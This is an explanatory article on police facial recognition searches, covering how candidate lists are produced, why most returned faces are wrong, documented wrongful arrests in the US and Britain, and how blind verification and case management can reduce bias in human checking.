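# Dividing the work in police facial recognition: who runs the search, who checks the result and who decides to act

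## What is a police face search, and why is its result only a lead?

Police use facial recognition software to suggest who an unknown person in an image might be. It compares the person's face with photographs of known people, often taken by police at earlier arrests, and returns those most similar to it. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida set up the first police system in 2001, according to Clare Garvie's *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), an article for the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). British forces have run face searches on a shared national database since 2013.

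Most agencies treat the result as a lead, meaning that it suggests whom to investigate but does not establish who the person is. British police call it "intelligence". Many forces also divide the work, so that the person who runs the search or checks the faces does not decide whether to make an arrest. They hope this will keep one person's trust in the software from leading directly to an arrest.

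The public guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, describes three kinds of search that police run. In a retrospective search, police compare a picture from footage of a past event with photographs on file. In a live search, police use a camera in a public place to compare passers-by with a watchlist of people police are looking for. In an officer-initiated mobile search, an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name, and a phone app suggests one. All police forces in England and Wales use retrospective searches, which leave the most time for a second and third person to check the result.

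### One search, from the camera to the case file

Suppose a man takes a phone from a shop counter and a camera above the door records him. An officer collects the footage, which in another case might come from a dashcam, a doorbell or social media. Nobody in the shop knows the man, so the officer in charge of the case sends the images to a colleague trained in facial recognition software and asks for a search.

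Someone now has to pick the frame to submit, called the probe image. A few seconds of video contain many frames, and in most of them the man is blurred, looking down or half hidden by his hood. The less of the face the picture shows, the less information the software and any later human checker have to compare. As of 2023, Garvie found no universal minimum standard for picture quality in the United States. Many systems also let the user edit the picture before searching. Cropping is fairly harmless, but she lists investigations in which officers pasted another person's eyes over a subject's closed ones, or replaced an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face from an internet image search. The algorithm cannot distinguish the original pixels from the added ones, so the faces it returns may look more like the edited picture than like the man himself.

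The software then finds the face in the probe image and turns its features into a numerical template. It compares this template with those of the photographs in the gallery, the database of known people. Each comparison yields a similarity score, a number for how alike the two face images are. The chance that a candidate is the right person also depends on the size of the gallery and whether the real offender is in it. Neither affects the score for a given pair of pictures, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that they show the same person.

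The search returns a candidate list of the most similar gallery pictures, usually in rank order. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the algorithm behind the British national database, explains that two settings control this list. One is the maximum number of candidates, and the other is the threshold, the similarity score below which the software does not report a candidate. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong faces but misses more offenders.

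In Britain, the threshold was raised after the laboratory found in 2024 that the algorithm returned more false candidates for some demographic groups. The higher threshold reduced both wrong candidates and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council, the forces' coordinating body, told chief constables of the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold the same month after feedback from operational police, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026).

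Next, a person compares the probe image with the candidates by eye and decides whether any of them shows the same man. Some candidates are easy to rule out. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) gives the example of a search for an older, bald white man that may return a young Black woman with a full head of hair, because the measurements the software compares happen to agree. Lookalikes are harder to rule out. Garvie notes that many algorithms give higher scores to a wrong face when it shares the subject's race, sex and age, and people confuse these faces too. The screen may also show each candidate's arrest history, which can tempt the checker to match the crime to the record instead of matching one face to the other.

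Often the search ends there because no face is a good enough match to pass on. If one is, it goes to the officer in charge of the case, who compares the two images again, considers them alongside other information from the inquiry, and decides what to do next.

### Three roles and two biases

A police face search involves three functions, whose names vary confusingly between local documents. The *operator* submits the probe image and runs the software. The *analyst* compares the probe image with the candidates by eye. The *investigating officer* is in charge of the case and decides what to do with the lead.

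These are functions, and one person may perform two of them. In the Home Office's description of the national database, the same trained person runs the search and makes the first visual check, acting as both operator and analyst, and the investigating officer makes a second check. Garvie describes a similar arrangement in the United States, where the officer who ran the search usually reviews the candidates. "A human checks every result" can therefore be true of quite different arrangements, so readers also need to know who checks and what that person already knew. Local procedures vary a good deal.

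People who check a machine's work, or their own, make two predictable kinds of mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to overlook or discount evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret evidence as supporting it.

Confirmation bias, unlike automation bias, can occur without a machine, but in a face search automation bias can easily set it off. Suppose the analyst in the shop case shows automation bias by ignoring a difference in the ears because the software ranked that candidate first. The investigating officer now has a name. When the named man says he was at work, the officer shows confirmation bias by treating this as a thin excuse and not ringing the employer. The officer may never have seen a similarity score.

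### Why the list is mostly wrong faces

The British gallery is the Police National Database, which forces across the United Kingdom share. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted over 19 million custody images in it, and police could run face searches on 16 million of them. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members of the UK Parliament, put the number of facial records at over 16.5 million in 2026. Nobody knows how many people these records cover, because police often hold several pictures of the same person.

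Police forces search the database often. POST reports 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. A Home Office factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition: factsheet* (2025), reports over 25,000 searches of the database a month, and Biometric Update's account of a 2026 inspection reports more than 300,000 requests a year. Use varies widely between forces. In the year to March 2026, two forces made over 25,000 requests each, and several made fewer than a thousand.

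Now some arithmetic. Write *N* for the number of pictures in the gallery and *f* for the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. A search makes *N* comparisons, and nearly all of them are between different people, so the expected number of wrong candidates is about *N* × *f*. Take *N* as 16.5 million and *f* as one in a million, which sounds like a superb machine:

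16,500,000 × 0.000001 = 16.5 wrong candidates per search.

For the right candidates, let *p* be the chance that the offender is in the gallery at all, and *h* the chance that the search returns him if he is. Suppose he is there half the time and the software finds him 90% of the time when he is. The expected number of right candidates is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per search. Over many such searches, the share of all returned candidates who are the right person is

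0.45 / (0.45 + 16.5) ≈ 0.027,

or about 3%. An error rate of one in a million has produced a list on which about 97 faces in 100 are wrong. Nothing has malfunctioned. The software had 16.5 million chances to be wrong and at most a handful to be right.

This is an idealised illustration and not a measurement of any police system. It assumes one false match rate for everybody, a list long enough to hold every candidate above the threshold, and one picture per person. (Where the gallery holds five pictures of one lookalike, the wrong candidates come in clumps, and there are fewer wrong *people* than wrong pictures.) The answer also moves a long way when the inputs do:

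| Assumption changed | Right candidates per search | Wrong candidates per search | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 16.5 | 3% |
| Poor image: offender found 45% of the time when in the gallery | 0.225 | 16.5 | 1% |
| Offender in the gallery one time in ten | 0.09 | 16.5 | 0.5% |
| Newer algorithm: a quarter of the false matches | 0.45 | 4.1 | 10% |
| List cut to the top candidate, who is right whenever the search finds the offender | 0.45 | 0.55 | 45% |

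The "quarter" in the table has a precedent at Cognitec, whose software searches the national database. The false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version of the software to 0.5% in a 2024 version, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The rate may have fallen by more or less for other groups.

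In the last row, cutting the list to one face removes most of the wrong candidates, but the remaining face is still wrong more often than right. Better software could not raise its chance of being right above 50%, because in half of these searches the offender isn't in the gallery. Those searches will always return an innocent person unless a threshold allows the list to be empty.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the national database's algorithm on a gallery of about 180,000 pictures, using probe images that were mostly sharp and well posed. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold of 0.9, it still found the right person 91.9% of the time, and it returned nobody in any of the 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery. That is much better than the one-in-a-million assumption would suggest.

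 At one in a million, those 3,914 searches should have thrown up about 700 wrong candidates.

Three things pull the other way. The national gallery is some 92 times larger than the test gallery, so errors too rare to show up in the test can become routine. Zero errors in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08% of searches, which becomes roughly 7% when the gallery grows 92-fold. (The probe images came from only 401 people, so even that bound is generous to the software.)

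Police also do not seem to search at 0.9. The Home Office reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the test that, at the police's own setting, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery. At 0.9 the rate was 91.9%, so the police setting must have been looser. When the subject was not in the gallery, the laboratory found that searches at 0.8 returned a wrong candidate 0.04% of the time for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. Scaled up 92-fold, the figure for Black women comes to about nine wrong candidates per search, within a factor of two of the illustration. The scaling is crude because the test gallery held equal numbers from each group, and a real custody gallery probably does not.

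Real probe images are worse than test images, and the Scottish figures give some idea of how much less often searches succeed in practice. Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the national database in 2023–24 and got 57 matches or leads, a rate of 1.5%. This is consistent with the 99% figure, which applies only when the offender is in the gallery and the picture is good. The Commissioner also blames low-quality Scottish custody images. But the rate suggests that, for at least one large force, it is optimistic to assume that the offender is in the gallery half the time and that the search finds them 90% of the time when they are.

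### Three claims inside the word "match"

Officers, journalists and software companies all use the word "match", which can mean any of three things. In the shop case, it could mean that the man on camera and the man in the custody photograph look alike, that they are the same man, or that this man stole the phone.

The software measures only how alike the two pictures are, and the analyst judges whether they show the same man. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, a face alone cannot settle that to the standard of a court, because human faces resemble one another in a way that fingerprints do not. Whether the man stole the phone is a separate question. Identifying him nearly settles it if the still shows him taking the phone, but if the still shows him walking in through the door, identifying him proves only that he entered the shop.

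Each step needs information that the previous step did not supply. In practice, a lead differs from evidence because it needs this further information. A lead is useful because it points to a person police can then investigate. They can find out where he was, whether he has the phone, and whether a witness who has not seen the search result knows him. Evidence has to support a claim about identity or guilt by itself, to someone who is free to doubt it. The Home Office's *Summary* treats face search results as leads. It describes them as "not evidential" and says users must look for corroboration before they take any operational or investigative decision.

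American forces use similar wording. The Michigan State Police print in capitals on their search reports that the document "is an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest". Probable cause is the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest. The New York Police Department's patrol guide also requires further investigation before an arrest or a warrant.

Garvie argues that the weaker a lead is, the more additional evidence an officer needs, and that nobody could say how weak a lead from a face search was. Researchers had tested algorithms and people separately, but as of 2023 she knew of no study that had comprehensively tested the two together as police use them. This is her answer to the reasonable objection that police act on weak leads every day, such as anonymous tips, without asking for an error rate. An officer who takes a face search for a near-certainty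 will stop looking for other evidence sooner than one who takes it for a tip.

Some officers treat a match as more than a lead. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (2026), from the inspectorate of police in England and Wales, reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. In the United States, Garvie found cases in which the lead was the police's main or only evidence of identity, and in some of them innocent people went to jail.

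## What went wrong in the known wrongful arrests?

In several of the best-documented wrongful arrests, one agency ran the face search and another decided to make the arrest, but dividing the work did not prevent the error. Usually the second agency treated the first one's lead as an identification. In a few cases, the search may have started from a picture of someone other than the offender.

Much of the detail comes from lawsuits, which give the claimant's side. Police in Fargo and Jacksonville dispute parts of these accounts. Lawyers write "upon information and belief" beside a claim they expect to prove but cannot yet.

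### Detroit: Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Cameras filmed him from above, and a baseball cap hid part of his face. Police eventually arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, represented him in his lawsuit, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes how the lead passed from one person to the next.

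In March 2019, a Detroit investigator picked a blurry still and sent it to a police intelligence analyst, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. The state police ran the search and sent back one name, on a sheet with their usual warning that it was only a lead. The sheet gave no similarity score and no other candidates, and Detroit police never asked for them. The matching picture came from Williams's expired driving licence, but his current licence photograph, which the state also held, had not come up as a likely match. That was a reason to doubt the match, though it didn't prove the match wrong, since pose and lighting also affect the score.

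A second detective took over in May. A salesperson had talked to the thief for about 25 seconds, but the company did not want to force its staff to appear in court. The detective therefore showed a photo lineup to a security consultant who had seen the thief only in the footage. Another detective had told the consultant that facial recognition had already found a match. She picked Williams by comparing the photographs with a still she had brought along, in effect repeating the analyst's job.

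The detective wrote his warrant request the same day. He called the search result a "hit" and left out that the consultant was not an eyewitness. His supervisors were out of the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping section signed it. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved it without seeing the video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When investigators showed him the still, he held it up beside his face and they could see that he was not the man in it.

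At least eight people or offices had handled the lead by then, but nobody had compared the picture with Williams in person until he did it himself. Nobody had asked where he was at the time of the theft, when he was driving home from work. The detective also thought the thief had probably robbed other shops, but the licence plate that police had from those thefts had no connection to Williams.

Detroit had no written policy on facial recognition when its investigator asked for this search. In April 2019 the city's intelligence unit adopted a rule that a second trained examiner must review a lead before it goes to a detective. The unit did not apply the rule to old leads, so nobody in Detroit went back to check the one naming Williams.

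In February 2023, nearly four years after Detroit adopted that rule, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and getting her children ready for school, and she spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public (2025). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man, lists her case among those in which a photo lineup followed a mistaken search. Her name reached the investigating officer, so either the second examiner agreed with the first or somebody skipped the rule.

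Woodruff sued and lost. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest and the hours in jail "troubling for many reasons", but ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer had not immediately known of any evidence pointing to Woodruff's innocence. The city had left the case by agreement in 2024, so the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) concerned only the officer, not the system around her. An innocent person can evidently go to jail even if nobody hid or ignored evidence that would clear her. Detroit has since tightened its rules, partly under a settlement with Robert Williams.

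### Jacksonville: Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson

Unlike in Woodruff's case, the investigating officer in Dillon's case allegedly had plenty of contrary evidence. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The ACLU believes these photographs, rather than a proper copy of the video, went into the face search.

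A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, ran the search and emailed the result to the investigating officer in Jacksonville Beach. The officer recorded "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant didn't ask anyone to review the result, and that his email included no warning about picture quality and no other candidates. If so, the officer received only one name and a number that could be mistaken for a probability.

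The officer rang Dillon that afternoon. Dillon told him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was him. In January an analyst searched the county's licence plate readers for the day of the incident and the days on either side, and found neither of Dillon's vehicles. That was weak evidence by itself, since he could have borrowed a car. But the restaurant manager had also told the officer that the suspect was a regular customer, which was harder to explain because each visit would have been a 600-mile round trip for Dillon.

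The manager nevertheless picked Dillon out of six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. Knowing a customer by sight would normally make her a better witness than a stranger who had glimpsed him once. But the software had picked Dillon because he looked like the offender, so a lineup built around its result could mislead even her. Having a different officer show her the photographs didn't help, because Dillon was still in the set due to that resemblance. Nobody showed the girl any photographs.

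Nobody worked on the case for the next six months. On 31 July 2024 the officer requested a warrant and cited the 93% match. According to the complaint, he left out the phone call, the plate search, the regular customer and the 300 miles. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy in Dillon's home county arrested him in August, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

The officer's department had a written order under which face search results were "strictly investigative leads" and officers were to act on the agency's "own identity determination". The order didn't explain how to make that determination. The ACLU argues that an officer could easily think a photo lineup was enough, and that this officer did.

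Everyone involved in Dillon's arrest could say that someone else was responsible. The deputy who arrested him told him it was not his office's investigation. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged solely to the state prosecutor. The Jacksonville sheriff said that if anyone offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office, although his own sergeant had supplied the "93% match". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared face database, blamed the officer in Jacksonville Beach. Responsibility was divided along with the work, and people who expect the next office to catch a mistake have less reason to look for it themselves.

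In Jalil Richardson's case, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office both ran the search and pursued the arrest. A man bought a stolen car in a grocery store car park in April 2025, and investigators ran a facial recognition search on a surveillance image of the seller. The search returned an "85 percent match" to Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that time cards showed he was at work while the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

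The sheriff's office says it is "incorrect to assume" that facial recognition decided the matter. The only other step that Reason could identify was a photo lineup, which investigators showed to the witness and the witness's brother. Both picked the suspect, but from photographs that police had assembled around the same search result, so their identifications were not independent of it.

It is unclear which pictures the search compared. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* cites a local television report that a deputy matched the footage against a fake Georgia identity card used in the sale. The television report did not specify whether the card carried Richardson's face. If it did, the software may have identified him correctly from a document that a thief had made.

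### Specialists in New York and Thames Valley

The New York Police Department has a dedicated Facial Identification Section, unlike forces that ask a neighbouring force for a search by email, but it still wrongfully arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a facial recognition search. Two months earlier, a woman in Manhattan had reported that a delivery man exposed himself to her. Police were looking for a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who weighed about 160 pounds, according to PetaPixel's *Police Arrest Impossible Suspect After Facial Recognition Blunder* (2025). Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall. He was also about 70 pounds heavier than the suspect and was driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn when the incident happened, according to S.T.O.P. (2025), a campaign group against surveillance.

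A perfect comparison of the two faces could have missed all of this, because a picture of a face doesn't show the person's height. The investigating officer was in a position to compare Williams with the description and to check where he had been. In ABC7 New York's *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*, police said they would never make an arrest "solely using facial recognition technology". That may be literally true of this arrest. According to K97 FM's *Black Man Wrongfully Jailed After NYPD Facial Recognition Error* (2025), a police spokesman said they also had the victim's identification, Williams's job at Amazon and his interview.

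The extra evidence was weaker than it sounds. The spokesman confirmed that police never asked Amazon to identify the delivery driver, though the company told Atlanta Black Star (*NYPD Bypassed Regular Police Work*, 2025) that it would have cooperated. When Williams swore in the interview that he was not the man, a detective answered that of course he would say so, a response that would discount any denial, true or false. Prosecutors dismissed the case in July.

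A dedicated unit also helps only if the search goes through it. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which provides defence lawyers to New Yorkers who cannot afford them, claims that a police unit in the Intelligence Division produces matches after the dedicated section has failed to find any. It also accuses the police of having the fire department run searches that police policy forbids. If these claims are right, a detective who gets no name from the specialists can ask somewhere else. The claims do not show who ran the search in Trevis Williams's case.

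A British case raises a similar doubt about specialists. Thames Valley Police's software matched Alvi Choudhury to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, and police arrested him at his home in Southampton, 100 miles away. He says he has never been to Milton Keynes. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, told the New Statesman that Thames Valley has about 40 trained "super recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and that nobody consulted them before the arrest. Neville trains these officers, so he has an interest in seeing them used. If his account is accurate, though, his complaint is fair, because the force had expert checkers but no step for consulting them. His account leaves open whether somebody else checked the match and what the investigating officer knew about Choudhury's movements.

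### Angela Lipps: the picture on a fake ID

In Angela Lipps's case, the alleged failure came earlier, in the choice of picture to search. A woman had used false identification to steal from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search, which returned a social media photograph of Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, the complaint Lipps filed in September 2026 alleges that the searched picture came from a fake ID the thief had used, and was not a confirmed image of the thief.

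If a thief uses a forged card with somebody else's face on it, even a flawless search will find that other person. The obvious precaution is to compare the candidate with footage of the thief at the counter. Lipps says she did not resemble the woman in the footage and that no bank witness had identified her.

West Fargo police passed the lead to a Fargo detective, who sought a nationwide warrant. Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent nearly six months in jail, until her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

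Unlike Jacksonville Beach in Dillon's case, which had a rule about leads, Fargo has acknowledged in court that its police had no written facial recognition policy and gave no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city stresses that other agencies ran the searches. It denies that its detective presented Lipps as positively identified or stopped investigating once he had her name, and says investigators also used other methods.

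### "Nick": the right face and the wrong man

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office made another wrongful arrest in May 2025, even though the facial recognition search worked correctly. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* identifies the arrested man only as Nick, a supermarket assistant manager with two young children. In an online sting, an undercover officer posed as a 13-year-old girl on a dating app, and a man sent the officer sexual messages and two photographs. Officers ran a facial recognition search on the photographs, identified Nick and arrested him six days after the conversation ended.

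The photographs did show Nick, but an impostor had taken them from the internet and sent them as pictures of himself. Police assumed that Nick had sent them. Checking the match again would not have exposed this mistake, because a second examiner, a super recogniser and someone who knew Nick well would all have agreed that the pictures showed him.

The account contained evidence against that assumption. Its profile picture did not match the photographs its owner had sent. According to The Florida Trib, data from the account would have led police to a man who had pleaded guilty to the same offence in 2019. In that case, investigators had identified him by running his phone number as well as his pictures. In Nick's case, the court documents give no sign of any investigation before the arrest beyond confirming that he was the man in the photographs. Nick spent a night in jail, and a court ordered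 him to live apart from his children. Legal fees and lost wages cost him $45,000 before prosecutors dropped the charges.

### How many cases are there?

In a court filing of July 2026, the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that resulted from police relying on an incorrect face search. More than half involved a witness who picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. The count has risen quickly from at least seven in the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, which the ACLU submitted to an Ohio appeal court in 2025. The fourteenth case became public in April 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*.

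This count covers only cases that somebody uncovered, and it depends on what one includes. Choudhury's arrest was in Britain, and Nick's search result was correct. The filing's list also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. A count could also include cases that may not have involved facial recognition. A Detroit woman named Crutchfield attributes her arrest to the technology, but police told Michigan Public (2025) that a licence plate led them to her and that they ran no face search.

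The number of known wrongful arrests from recent years will probably grow, because some cases take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021, and her case became public almost five years later. Defendants often do not know that a face search led police to them. The ACLU cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell them. An innocent person who pleads guilty may never find out, and the case will look as though the software identified the right person.

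Sometimes the police discover the mistake and it still goes unrecorded. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system matched him to a man banned from the casino. A detective later watched bodycam footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Court records show that she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

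Calculating an error rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of arrests that followed a face search. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of 1,000 arrests but 0.015% of 100,000. Police disclose so little that nobody can tell which rate is closer to the truth, and fifteen is itself a minimum. For the same reason, the share of wrongful arrests that involved a lineup doesn't show how much lineups raise the risk. Measuring that would require knowing how many *correct* arrests also involved a lineup.

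### Where each case failed

In the cases of Robert Williams, Dillon and Lipps, one agency ran the search and another decided to seek an arrest. Detroit's rules also separated these tasks in Woodruff's case, and added a second examiner. Separating the tasks did not prevent the poor choice of picture, the loss of detail in the handover or the failure to look for contrary evidence. In the two Detroit cases and Dillon's, more people agreed with the lead as it was passed on, but the search result had shaped what they were looking at.

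All eight cases went wrong at the decision to act. Every wrongful arrest does, so this does not show that the decision is the weakest stage. When an analyst rejects a lookalike at the check, no arrest or lawsuit follows, so publicised cases cannot show how often the earlier stages work. In the table, "unclear" means that the public accounts cited above do not settle the point.

| Case | Who searched, who decided | Search | Check | Handover | Decision |
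|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | State police; city detective | Blurry still, face partly hidden | No second examiner in Detroit | One name, without score or other candidates | Lineup with someone who never saw the thief; whereabouts not checked |
| Porcha Woodruff | Separate under Detroit's rules | Pointed to an innocent woman | Two-examiner rule did not stop the lead | Unclear | Search and lineup agreed on the wrong person |
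| Robert Dillon | Sheriff's sergeant; officer in another force | Photograph of a screen (alleged) | No second reviewer (alleged) | "93% match" without a warning (alleged) | Contrary evidence left out of the warrant request (alleged) |
| Jalil Richardson | Same sheriff's office | May have involved a fake ID | Unclear | Unclear | Distance and time cards did not stop the arrest |
| Trevis Williams | Unclear, though the force has a face unit | Pointed to an innocent man | Unclear | Unclear | Height and weight did not fit; nobody asked Amazon |
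| Alvi Choudhury | Unclear | Pointed to an innocent man | Super recognisers not consulted (Neville's claim) | Unclear | Arrest 100 miles from the burglary |
| Angela Lipps | West Fargo investigator; Fargo detective | Picture from a fake ID (alleged) | Unclear | Receiving force had no policy or in-house training | No witness identification; identity not properly checked (alleged) |
| "Nick" | Same sheriff's office | Correct match to stolen photographs | Comparing faces could not reveal the error | Unclear | Police took the man in the pictures for the sender |

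## How is dividing the work meant to prevent such errors?

A second person protects an innocent suspect only if that person could reach a different answer from the first. In Detroit and Jacksonville Beach, people later in the process mostly worked from the answer they were given. A police force can make a different answer more likely through skill, information, incentives and accountability.

Most obviously, dividing the work lets a force give the job of comparing photographs to someone who has trained for it and whose results the force has tested. This matters because some people are much better than others at comparing photographs of strangers. The person also needs enough time, and permission to answer "I can't tell". As of 2023, most American jurisdictions required no training or certification for the people who review candidate lists, according to Garvie's article for the NACDL.

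Dividing the work includes limiting what the analyst knows. An analyst who has not heard the officer's theory of the case, seen the similarity score or learned a colleague's verdict has to judge from the faces. Case files, emails and search screens tend to reveal all three, so somebody has to deliberately keep this information from the analyst.

Garvie lists the wish to find a match and make an arrest among the pressures on reviewers. A reviewer with no stake in the arrest can reject a proposed match more easily, provided that the officer who wants the answer does not choose the reviewer or influence their promotion.

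Each step needs a named person responsible for it and a record made at the time, so that investigators can find the step that failed if an arrest turns out to be wrong. Keeping a record may also improve the judgement, because someone who has to list the differences between two faces may notice how many there are.

A force can create separate job titles without getting any of these benefits. Suppose the officer in the shop case emails an analyst: "The system gives 0.93 for this man, he has two previous thefts and a colleague agrees it's him. Can you confirm?" Even if the analyst is highly skilled and works in another building, the officer has encouraged them to use that skill to justify an answer and has given them a reason to suspect a known thief. If the analyst then signs a form, the signature records only that they agreed.

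### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

Forensic scientists faced the same problem with fingerprints and DNA, and a mistake by the FBI in 2004 shows how it arises. That March, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent the FBI a digital image. An examiner named Green marked seven points where a ridge ended or forked, then searched a database of prints from more than 47 million people.

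One of the candidates was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Green identified him as the source of the print, a second examiner verified the identification, and their unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May as a material witness, a person whose testimony may matter to a case. He spent 14 days in custody before the FBI withdrew the identification. By then, Spanish police had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

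Investigators could check what Green had seen against Daoud's prints. *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that after looking at Mayfield's print, Green had changed five of his seven original points to fit it better, though four of those five had been right the first time. He then charted 15 similarities, including five features that did not exist on Daoud's finger. The inspector general called this circular reasoning, because Green had used the clear print to decide what the blurred one showed.

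The FBI had skilled examiners and, to a large extent, the right incentives. The verifier, John Massey, was an experienced retired examiner who worked on contract. He did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion. But Massey knew Green's verdict, and FBI policy did not require him to record his reasoning. He later declined an interview, so nobody could establish how he had reached his conclusion. The unit chief admitted that his high regard for both men had biased his own review.

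The Office of the Inspector General nevertheless did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Colleagues said Massey would not let another examiner's opinion sway him, and Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, also identified Mayfield. But Moses later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he too knew the FBI's answer, which makes his agreement weaker evidence. Mayfield's print was also unusually similar to that of the person who had actually left the print, with as many as 10 features in roughly the same positions, so a blind examiner might have made the same mistake.

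The FBI laboratory's later failure to reconsider the identification is better evidence that background information matters. On 13 April, Spanish police reported that they disagreed with the identification. Two days later the laboratory said it was "absolutely confident", without having found out why the Spanish disagreed. By then its examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, neither of which they knew when they first identified him. The unit chief conceded that the laboratory might have re-examined the identification more sceptically if it had involved someone without this background. The inspector general concluded that these facts, which were irrelevant to whether the fingerprints matched, had probably contributed to the failure to reconsider.

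### Controlling what the checker knows

In *blind verification*, the second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing what the first concluded. The second examiner can often guess that conclusion from the request, even if the form omits the first examiner's name. If colleagues ask for a check only after finding a match, the request itself reveals that the first examiner found one.

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI tried to remove these clues. Examiners could previously choose their own verifier. If that person declined to confirm the match, a supervisor could pick another without recording the refusal. Under the new rules, a supervisor chose the blind verifier from a different team and supplied an unmarked photograph instead of a search screen. The laboratory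 also sent some exclusions and inconclusive results for blind checking, so that a request no longer implied a match. Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess the earlier verdict.

A stricter version would include decoys, which are pairs of prints that look alike but come from different people. The Justice Department's inspector general recommended using them in a small percentage of all verifications, according to the office's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* (2006). The FBI tried to build some, found the work slow and difficult, and chose its other approach. One of the inspector general's consultants had warned that convincing decoys are hard to find among fingerprints. They should be easier to find among faces, because every search of a large gallery produces new lookalikes.

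A *case manager* reads the whole file and passes on only what the comparison requires, which protects the first examiner as well as the second from irrelevant information. In a face search, the analyst needs both pictures and should know their dates, since a face changes in ten years. The analyst does not need the arrest history, the witness's account or the officer's opinion of the suspect.

Filtering cannot remove all potentially biasing information, because the pictures themselves contain some of it. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) lists five sources of bias: the evidence from the scene, the known sample, facts about the case, expectations from past work, and the culture of the organisation. A still of a man pocketing a phone shows the crime as well as his face. A custody photograph reveals that police have arrested the person before. A case manager can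 crop the still, but cannot hide the earlier arrest from an analyst who knows that the gallery contains only custody photographs.

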